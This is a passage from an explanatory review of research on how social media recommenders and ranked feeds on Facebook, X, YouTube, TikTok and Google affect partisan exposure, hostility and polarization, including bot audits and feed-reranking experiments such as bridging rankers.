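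| Clicked | 21% | 30% |

Friends accounted for nearly all of the drop among liberals, but among conservatives clicking mattered almost as much as friends. Ranking made conservatives 5% less likely to see a cross-cutting article than an agreeable one, and they were then 17% less likely to click on it. For liberals, the figures were 8% for ranking and 6% for clicking.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did. For liberals, this is true only if having like-minded friends counts as a choice. Facebook friendships come largely from school, family and work, as the study notes, so much of that sorting may be induced homophily.

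The sample is a weakness, because most people do not state their politics in a profile, and those who do may have more partisan friends or click more selectively. The stages also overlap. Facebook's ranker used data on which websites a user had clicked on before, so some of its effect came from users' earlier choices. But links lower in the feed get fewer clicks, and the researchers removed this effect from their estimates for clicking without adding it to those for ranking, so the ranker's full effect may have been somewhat larger than 5% or 8%.

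### Counting by website or by page

González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the comparison for the 2020 election with combined data on 208 million American users, which largely avoids the problem with the earlier sample. They measured segregation, or how much the news differed between liberals and conservatives. It was already high in the news users could have seen, higher in what the ranker showed them, and higher again in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience.

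Solomon Messing, who had co-written the 2015 study and since left Facebook, disputed the ranker's role in this. His letter was published with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). He objected that the result depends on whether one counts websites or pages. As with the 2009 browsing figures, a site can have a mixed audience even if liberals and conservatives read different pages on it. González-Bailón and colleagues found that segregation rose after ranking when they counted by website. Counting by page gave higher segregation both before and after ranking, and Messing saw no meaningful difference between the two stages.

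In their reply, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer did not dispute the total by page, but argued that it hid opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news posted by friends and by the public accounts Facebook calls Pages, and greatly reduced it in news posted in groups. It also increased segregation among people with a strong interest in politics. So the small total fairly describes how much ranking divided Facebook's audience overall, but it is a poor guide to how ranking affected users who belonged to no groups.

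During the same election, Guess and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds in an experiment with about 23,000 users. Here too, the effect of ranking depends on what one counts. Ranking increased the share of all posts that came from like-minded sources, but Messing points out that it reduced the political posts users saw from those sources.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing adds that much earlier research also counted by website and therefore understated how divided audiences are.

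### Eighteen accounts on Twitter

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used the same automated accounts that tested Twitter's Who to Follow feature in 2022. It compared the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked and chronological feeds, twice a day for more than three weeks around the midterm elections. Because of Twitter's restrictions, the study had complete data from only 18 accounts.

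The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Accounts that followed mostly people on the right saw authors who were on average 1.54 points further right than those seen by accounts that followed mostly people on the left. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed moved the average author only 0.12 points, about a thirteenth as much, and the shift was to the right for every group.

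The ranker had larger effects on the accuracy and topics of the posts shown. For accounts with right-leaning networks, the share of sessions that included a false or unsupported story about the election rose from 14% to 28%. For accounts with left-leaning networks, election posts fell from 31% of the feed to 25%.

A chronological feed also doesn't perfectly reflect whom someone follows. For accounts with left-leaning or mixed networks, chronological feeds were further left than the networks themselves, probably because the people on the left posted more often.

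These accounts never reacted to posts, so the ranker had little to learn from, and 0.12 may be too low for a user like Dana. But among the real users Gauthier and colleagues studied, the gap between the parties was also much larger than the ranker's effect.

### Following every recommendation on YouTube

YouTube viewers can watch recommended videos from channels they have never followed, so the recommender could matter more there. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues tested this in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), using 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser watched 30 seconds each of 100 political videos, all from one category on a scale from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

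For browsers that had watched very left videos, the first video on the homepage was also very left 58% of the time. For browsers that had watched very right videos, it was very right 65.5% of the time. Across the first eight videos, these shares fell to 34% and 48%. The first video came from the opposing side 16% of the time for the left-watching browsers and 8% for the right-watching ones.

Following the recommendations hardly changed how extreme the matching videos were. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right browsers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left ones. Haroon and colleagues had described slightly larger shifts as evidence of "increasingly radical content" in a 2022 preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* In the published version, they call the shifts small.

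The share of recommendations from channels that other researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the browsers came across at least one such recommendation.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in real people. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 American adults installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The researchers classed some channels as extremist, such as those of white supremacists, and others as "alternative", a broad category that included Joe Rogan's. They then counted how often a recommendation led someone into a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time.

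| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was more extreme than the channel they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most views of alternative and extremist channels came from people who had already chosen such channels. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. About half the views of each type came through links from outside YouTube, not much more than the 42% for mainstream news.

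The study cannot show how the subscribers first found these channels. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less of this material. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the older version may already have drawn in the people most open to it.

### Why automated accounts can exaggerate

Haroon and colleagues' 36% and Chen and colleagues' 3% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different lists of channels and one counted people who subscribed to none of the channels on its list. But much of the gap probably comes from how the automated browsers behaved.

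The browsers accepted every recommendation. If 2% of recommendations lead to a problematic channel, a browser that plays 20 in a row has about a 33% chance of reaching at least one. A person who accepts one in ten of those 20 recommendations has about a 4% chance. People also choose which recommendations to accept, and most may pass over an extremist video even when it is at the top of the list.

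The browsers had also watched only political videos, all from one part of the spectrum. Mainstream news, alternative and extremist channels together made up only about 7% of the videos that Chen and colleagues' participants watched. A history of 100 partisan videos, with no cooking or football, is likely to lead a recommender to suggest more politics.

Automated accounts can also make a feed look less personalised than it is. In a pilot test for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan election videos did not receive noticeably partisan recommendations, so the researchers had to make them search for partisan channels too. Ibrahim and colleagues' TikTok accounts had received partisan recommendations from watching alone, so small differences in how automated accounts behave may determine what an audit finds.

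### Bots that copy a real person

One-sided recommendations do not prove that the recommender makes a person's viewing more one-sided, because the person might have watched something more partisan without it (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*).

Researchers took the YouTube histories of 125 people from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many who watched far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

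The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied people's viewing. The difference was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. It also appeared after someone had watched several far-right videos in quick succession, when one might expect the recommender to give those videos too much weight.

These results are compatible with Haroon and colleagues' audit. Suppose 90% of the news someone watches is far right, but only 60% of the news YouTube recommends to them is. An auditor who saw only the recommendations would call them one-sided, yet following them would make the person's viewing more varied. The browsers in the audit had watched only one category of video, and fewer than half of their first eight recommendations came from that category.

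Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. After watching 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, some bots switched to the history of someone who watched moderate news. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to change when the far-right history was longer.

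The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the viewing histories they copied came only from desktop computers. Recommendations may also have been less partisan partly because they were less political, for example if they led from a news channel to music. The copied histories also reflect any tastes people had acquired from earlier recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 would not have pushed far-right viewers further over their next 60 videos, but it does not explain how they became far-right viewers.

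### What Google showed and what people clicked

In search, users first have to say what they want. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) recorded the results that several hundred American volunteers saw during the 2018 and 2020 elections, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited. It scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the average gap in these scores between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

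| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results was small, close to the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Differences in what people searched for, and in traits such as age, largely explained it. The gap in all the news people visited was as large as the difference between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart.

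*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) supports this with evidence that news sites' visitors were more politically mixed when they arrived through Google. Neither result is much evidence about social feeds, which have to predict what users want without a query.

### Feeds that depend less on follows

Companies have since changed all the systems these studies describe. The Facebook studies covered feeds that consisted mostly of posts from friends, Pages and groups, but González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has added posts chosen purely by algorithm since 2020. When a feed draws on the whole platform, what users see depends less on their friends and more on the ranker. The 5% and 8% figures from 2015 are therefore poor estimates for any large feed today.

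Ibrahim and colleagues contrast TikTok's For You feed with YouTube, where viewers usually choose the next video from a list. TikTok plays the next video automatically, and users can influence later ones only through how they react. Even so, earlier research cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* suggests that 30% to 50% of the feed reflects a user's known interests and the rest is new material.

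*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) audited TikTok and found a tilt towards Republican content. The tilt came mainly from videos attacking the other party, and differences in likes, views, shares, comments or followers did not explain it. The researchers could classify only the 23% of videos with English transcripts, but a check on a sample of the rest found a similar partisan mix.

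*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined the complaint that TikTok quietly hides posts on one side of an issue. Across three disputed topics, it found no evidence that an account's stance reduced its reach by a moderate or large amount. This does not contradict the election audit, because posts from both sides could reach equally large audiences even if TikTok showed them unequally to Democrats and Republicans.

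The newer evidence from X, such as Morosini and colleagues' audit, also points more to a political slant than to a narrowing of what users see. According to Duskin and colleagues, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's audit of X during the 2024 election found that feeds tilted to the right for accounts that followed nobody. For accounts that did follow people, whom they followed still had a large effect on their feeds.

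The direction of the slant varies. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examined YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Videos by far-left figures appeared 444,116 times and those by far-right figures 150,927 times, while those by centrists and moderates on both sides appeared fewer than 1,500 times in total. Recommendations also tended to match the politics of the videos already watched. The totals alone do not show how much of this imbalance came from the recommender, since the far left may have posted more videos or attracted more viewers.

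None of these recent audits covers Instagram. The Twitter and Facebook studies were informative because they compared the platform's feed with a chronological list of followed accounts, but such a list is no longer a realistic alternative to feeds like TikTok's. Random delivery, which Kalra used in India, is another possible comparison, but only a platform can switch it on for real users.

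## What ranked feeds do to opinions

A feed can be one-sided or hostile without changing what its readers think. Researchers test for an effect on opinions by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people and comparing their later survey answers with those of people whose feeds stayed the same.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and the opposing one. If Dana, a Democrat, rates Democrats at 80 degrees and Republicans at 25 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, her gap is 55 degrees.

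### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The company could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had reduced the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

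Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Over the same three months, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but, for some of their 23,377 participants, moved down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including posts unrelated to politics. The table shows how each change affected the mix of posts on Facebook.

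| Source of posts | Usual ranked feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

The chronological feed contained fewer posts from each political side and more from sources with no clear leaning. It cut uncivil posts by almost half, but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. People with chronological feeds also spent less time on the platforms and engaged less with what they saw.

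Chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarization, either in users' feelings about the parties or in their positions on issues. Users with these feeds also knew about as much about the election as the others and were about as likely to vote.

Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts by much more, from about 143 a day to 92. Participants engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, much as users on random delivery in India did with toxic posts. The researchers found no significant effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. In the eighth, people who saw fewer like-minded posts favoured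 their own side's candidates by 0.056 standard deviations more, but this could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that most of what people saw on Facebook was not about politics. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. At 267 posts a day, the average in the experiment, such a user would have seen about ten like-minded political posts, and the treatment would have removed about four of them. Participants would still have heard from their friends, watched television and read the news elsewhere.

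Nyhan and colleagues add that people are hard to persuade during a bitter election. For ethical reasons, they chose not to show anyone more like-minded posts, but they warn that doing so could increase polarization more than removing such posts reduces it.

In a third Meta experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. Iyer reports that this reduced the political news they saw but again did not change polarization.

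### A ranker that changed during the experiment

Facebook changed its ranker while Guess and colleagues were studying it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected the ranked feed they used for comparison.

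Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency changes from a separate set of Facebook data. After election day, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%, and it stayed lower until March 2021. In the original experiment, untrustworthy posts made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary ranker would have reduced the share by only about 22%. The correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day, or larger, because a surge of false election stories may have offset part of the fall.

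The original researchers replied that they stood by their conclusions. They agreed that their results applied only to the ranker Facebook was using at the time, and noted that their paper had warned that a different ranker might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely.

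The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranker protects people from misinformation. It also leaves open whether the ordinary ranker would have polarized people more than the emergency version did. It matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and so presumably got the same emergency changes.

### Switching X's ranker on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed before the researchers changed it. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one, because X let users choose between the two. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological feed. Working without X's involvement, the team randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and then surveyed them again.

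The table shows the answers of people who stayed on their original feed and of people who switched.

| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
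| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the ranker on shifted people's opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5% of other people. Turning the ranker off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant, even though that comparison included about three times as many people. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people supported.

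Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Users who switched away from it generally kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds that people would have seen at the end of the study. Among people who started with chronological feeds, those who then spent seven weeks on the ranked one had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. Only 599 people in the whole study supplied feeds at that stage, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

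The answers in the table fit this account. After seven weeks with the ranker, the people who had switched to it answered much like those who had used it all along. But people had chosen their original feeds, and the chronological users were older, more educated and more likely to use X to follow the news. The contrast between turning the ranker on and turning it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who likes to control what they read might choose a chronological feed and also react more strongly to a ranked one.

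A better test would randomly assign new users to a feed when they join. Researchers could then make some of them unfollow the accounts that the ranker had introduced, and see whether their opinions moved back.

The result is better evidence of slant than of an echo chamber. The average opinion moved right, rather than each party moving further to its own side, and people felt no colder towards the opposing party. Most of the movement seems to have come from Republicans and Independents. As a Democrat, Dana would probably have changed her mind little over the summer. It was also unusual that she followed four new activists, because the experiment found no increase in following liberal accounts.

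However, if Republicans moved right while Democrats stayed where they were, the parties ended up further apart on these issues. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

The shift may go in a different direction elsewhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the conservative shift on X as a possible by-product of ranking by engagement. He thinks conservative posts happened to attract the most engagement on X at the time, and that in another country the most engaging posts might come from the left.

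### Ten days with more or less hostility

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes the whole mix of accounts people see, so any part of that mix could cause a change in opinion. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked only one kind of post, those expressing partisan animosity.

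Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Each participant installed a browser extension that could re-order their ranked feed on X before they saw it. A language model checked every political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. These posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw.

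For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts collected from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
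| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Plausible range | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Both ranges come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the researchers planned both comparisons in advance and the effects went in opposite directions, as expected. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few of them can have guessed what the researchers wanted to find.

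The researchers compare each shift with about three years' change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it could mislead, because the national change has lasted and nobody knows whether the shifts in the experiment did. The last survey came one day after the experiment. By then, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

Participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. The effect might be smaller for people who see little politics, or outside an election campaign.

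The two changes had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. At least among these users, a ranker could therefore spread hostile posts just by showing more political posts.

### One-sided videos and opposing views

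Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile a feed was, but most worries about filter bubbles are about one-sided feeds. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided video recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

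In three of the experiments, liberals began with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random. Everyone then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the rabbit hole idea by showing people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

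The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the laboratory where some of the researchers work, mentions one exception, a slight move to the right among conservatives. The increasingly extreme videos did not make people more extreme. The opening video did influence moderates, so the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

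The two versions differed only slightly in how many agreeable videos a viewer would watch. Suppose she prefers agreeable videos by two to one, about the average preference in Hart and colleagues' review, and chooses four videos after the first. About 2.7 of the four would agree with her if the recommendations were balanced, and about 3.2 if they were slanted. The slanted version follows the last video she watched, so if she chooses one from the other side, most of the next recommendations also come from that side. The experiment therefore tested the effect of roughly half an extra agreeable video in a session that averaged 23 minutes.

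Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a few susceptible people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It combines a mathematical model with experiments on hundreds of people. The rankings in these experiments changed as participants used them, so they included part of the feedback loop that an experiment with fixed recommendation rules leaves out.

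In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues tested how seeing posts from the other side affects people's political views. They paid regular Twitter users, both Democrats and Republicans, to follow an automated account for a month. The account shared messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

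This resembles the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulated users. But the economist Ro'ee Levy found the opposite in a Facebook experiment published in 2021. People he encouraged to follow news outlets from the other side came to feel less negative about the opposing party, though their political opinions did not measurably change.

Bail's and Levy's results could both be right, because Bail measured policy opinions and Levy's main effect was on feelings about the parties. The sources also differed, and a politician attacking one's own party is probably more irritating than an ordinary news report. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment increased the number of posts people saw from the opposing side from about 55 a day to 71 and produced no detectable backlash. Most of those posts were presumably not political, and many came from friends.

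### What could reconcile the results

The length of the experiments explains their results less well than one might expect. Half an hour of videos may well be too short to change anyone's politics, but the Meta experiments found no effect over three months, while Piccardi and colleagues found one within ten days. Much longer exposure could still matter, and researchers have since tested alternative rankers for six months.

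Differences between platforms are a more promising explanation. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook feed, but about half of the posts in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. Any change to political posts would therefore affect a much larger share of what people saw on X.

The experiments also changed different kinds of posts. Quattrociocchi, commenting on the X experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argued that changing a feed's political mix often has little effect, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable one. The table gives rough estimates of how many posts each experiment changed, based on average feeds.

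| Experiment | Change in a typical day's feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 51 fewer like-minded posts and 1 fewer uncivil post | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues (Facebook) | 4 fewer uncivil posts, among many other changes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved down | 15 fewer hostile posts | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
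| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts added | 4 more hostile posts | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |

The comparison with Nyhan and colleagues supports Quattrociocchi's argument, because removing 51 posts from like-minded sources hardly changed the number of uncivil posts and had no detectable effect. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference. If people's ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a two-degree shift would be 0.1 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect on affective polarization about a fifth that size.

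The results from Facebook's chronological feed fit this pattern less well. The feed removed about as many uncivil posts as Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts, but it had no detectable effect. However, an uncivil post may be nonpolitical, like a rude joke about football. The chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, which could have offset any benefit. An experiment that moved only hostile partisan posts up or down on Facebook would settle this.

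The choice of measure also affects which effects a study can detect. Suppose a ranker moves everyone two points to the right on a scale from 0 to 100, so the average Democrat goes from 30 to 32 and the average Republican from 70 to 72. The gap between them is still 40, and a study of polarization would find no effect. Several of Nyhan and colleagues' measures recorded how consistently people sided with their own camp. A general shift to the right would raise these scores for conservatives and lower them for liberals, so the overall average would change little. Gauthier and colleagues could detect such a shift because they scored opinions from left to right.

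Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about a current investigation and a foreign leader, but not on feelings about political parties. One reason they suggest is that such opinions may change more easily than feelings about a party that someone has supported for decades.

An experiment that turns a ranker off will miss any lasting effects of early exposure. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had used it for years. This is some evidence against a slow build-up, but even the recent members had already used a ranked feed. Guess and colleagues add that their participants' friends still had ranked feeds and could pass on what they saw there. Authors also kept writing for an audience that mostly saw ranked feeds.

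Leaving a platform removes both the ranker and the accounts it led people to follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. In 2020, researchers had some of 19,857 Facebook users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Fewer of those who did reported voting for Trump, relative to his opponent, but the difference did not meet the researchers' preset standard of evidence. These results fit the idea that followed accounts matter, but they are weak evidence for it because people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their arguments and everything else on it.

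Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose that seeing fewer like-minded posts had made 1% of users less polarized by a full standard deviation and had not affected anyone else. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, about half the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could detect, but 1% of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users is 2.3 million people. Opposite reactions can also cancel out, if some people warm to the other side when they see more of it and others react as Bail's Republicans did.

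Nyhan and colleagues looked for such differences in 272 subgroup comparisons, based on traits such as ideology, political knowledge and how much like-minded content people had seen before. None showed a significant effect. This makes a large effect on any of those groups unlikely, but the people most at risk may have no such trait in common, or may rarely join academic studies. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube study, 0.6% of participants did most of the extremist viewing. The same share of Nyhan and colleagues' sample would be about 140 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

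## Feed designs that weaken the loop

X's engineers can change how Dana's past behaviour affects what she sees next, though they cannot choose her friends or tell her what to believe. They could score posts differently, show her some posts that her behaviour would not have selected, ask her what she wants, or stop ranking posts. Given homophily and selective exposure, each change would probably have a different result.

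| Change to the feed | Effect on the loop | What the sociology would predict |
|---|---|---|
| A different objective | Clicks and replies count for less | Less hostility, but the people Dana follows still resemble her |
| More variety | Some posts do not depend on past engagement | Dana skips much of what she disagrees with |
| User control | Her instructions replace her clicks | Less bait and more agreement |
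| Chronological order | Engagement no longer affects the order | A feed about as mixed as the accounts she follows |

### What makes a post bridging

Bridging content consists of posts that people on both sides of a divide would probably value. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several rankers that favour bridging content and used two methods to find it.

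The first method scores a post on how it is written. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how strongly the post shows qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The bridging score is the average of these ratings. A stricter version subtracts the average rating for negative qualities, such as insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.

The two versions can rank the same posts differently. Suppose an angry appeal for flood victims gets 0.8 for compassion, 0.2 for curiosity and 0.5 for reasoning, an average of 0.5. A calm post about bus fares gets 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 0.4, so the appeal ranks higher. But suppose the appeal also averages 0.3 on the negative qualities, mainly because of its outrage, and the post about fares averages 0.05. The stricter version subtracts these averages, which gives the appeal 0.2 and the post about fares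 0.35, so the post about fares ranks higher.

The second method uses a language model to estimate whether the average Democrat and the average Republican would each find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. The post qualifies only if both would. This is closer to the definition of bridging than the first method, because a gentle and well-reasoned post can still argue for something that half the country rejects. But both methods rely on a language model's estimates rather than approval from real people on the two sides.

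Automated ratings of comments can be wrong in unexpected ways. Stray and colleagues dropped Perspective's nuance rating because it mostly measured comment length. They also dropped its profanity rating because it flagged too many constructive posts.

### Five rankers for six months

The researchers chose two of the five rankers, and the other three won a competition judged by academics. The table shows what each ranker did and how it affected an index of affective polarization, which combined ratings of the two parties with how comfortable people were having friends from each.

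| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with constructive wording | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted the negative qualities | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties should value | Not significant |
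| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take a typically conservative view, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When they opened one of these sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could re-order, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The researchers assigned a seventh of the participants to each ranker and left the rest, the control group, with the platforms' own rankings. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same half-second delay, so participants couldn't tell which group they were in from the loading speed.

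The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. They answered surveys when they joined, the week before the presidential election, and the week before the inauguration. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the five rankers together.

| Outcome | Change with the new rankers, combined |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization index | −0.027 standard deviations |
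| Gap between ratings of own party and the other | −1.5 degrees |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports violence. Add News was designed to improve knowledge of the news but did not.

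The fall in polarization is small and would move someone in the middle of the population past about 1% of other people. Stray and colleagues compare this 1.5-degree fall with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but the 2.1 degrees were all added warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party.

The result could also be partly luck. It only just met the usual standard of evidence, and the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed, and they were unrelated to each other, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would meet that standard. All five rankers appeared to lower polarization, which is reassuring, but less so than five separate experiments would be, because they shared a control group. An unusual rise in polarization in that group would have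 made every ranker appear to lower it. A better reason to believe the result is that Piccardi and colleagues, and Levy before them, found effects of a similar size in the same direction.

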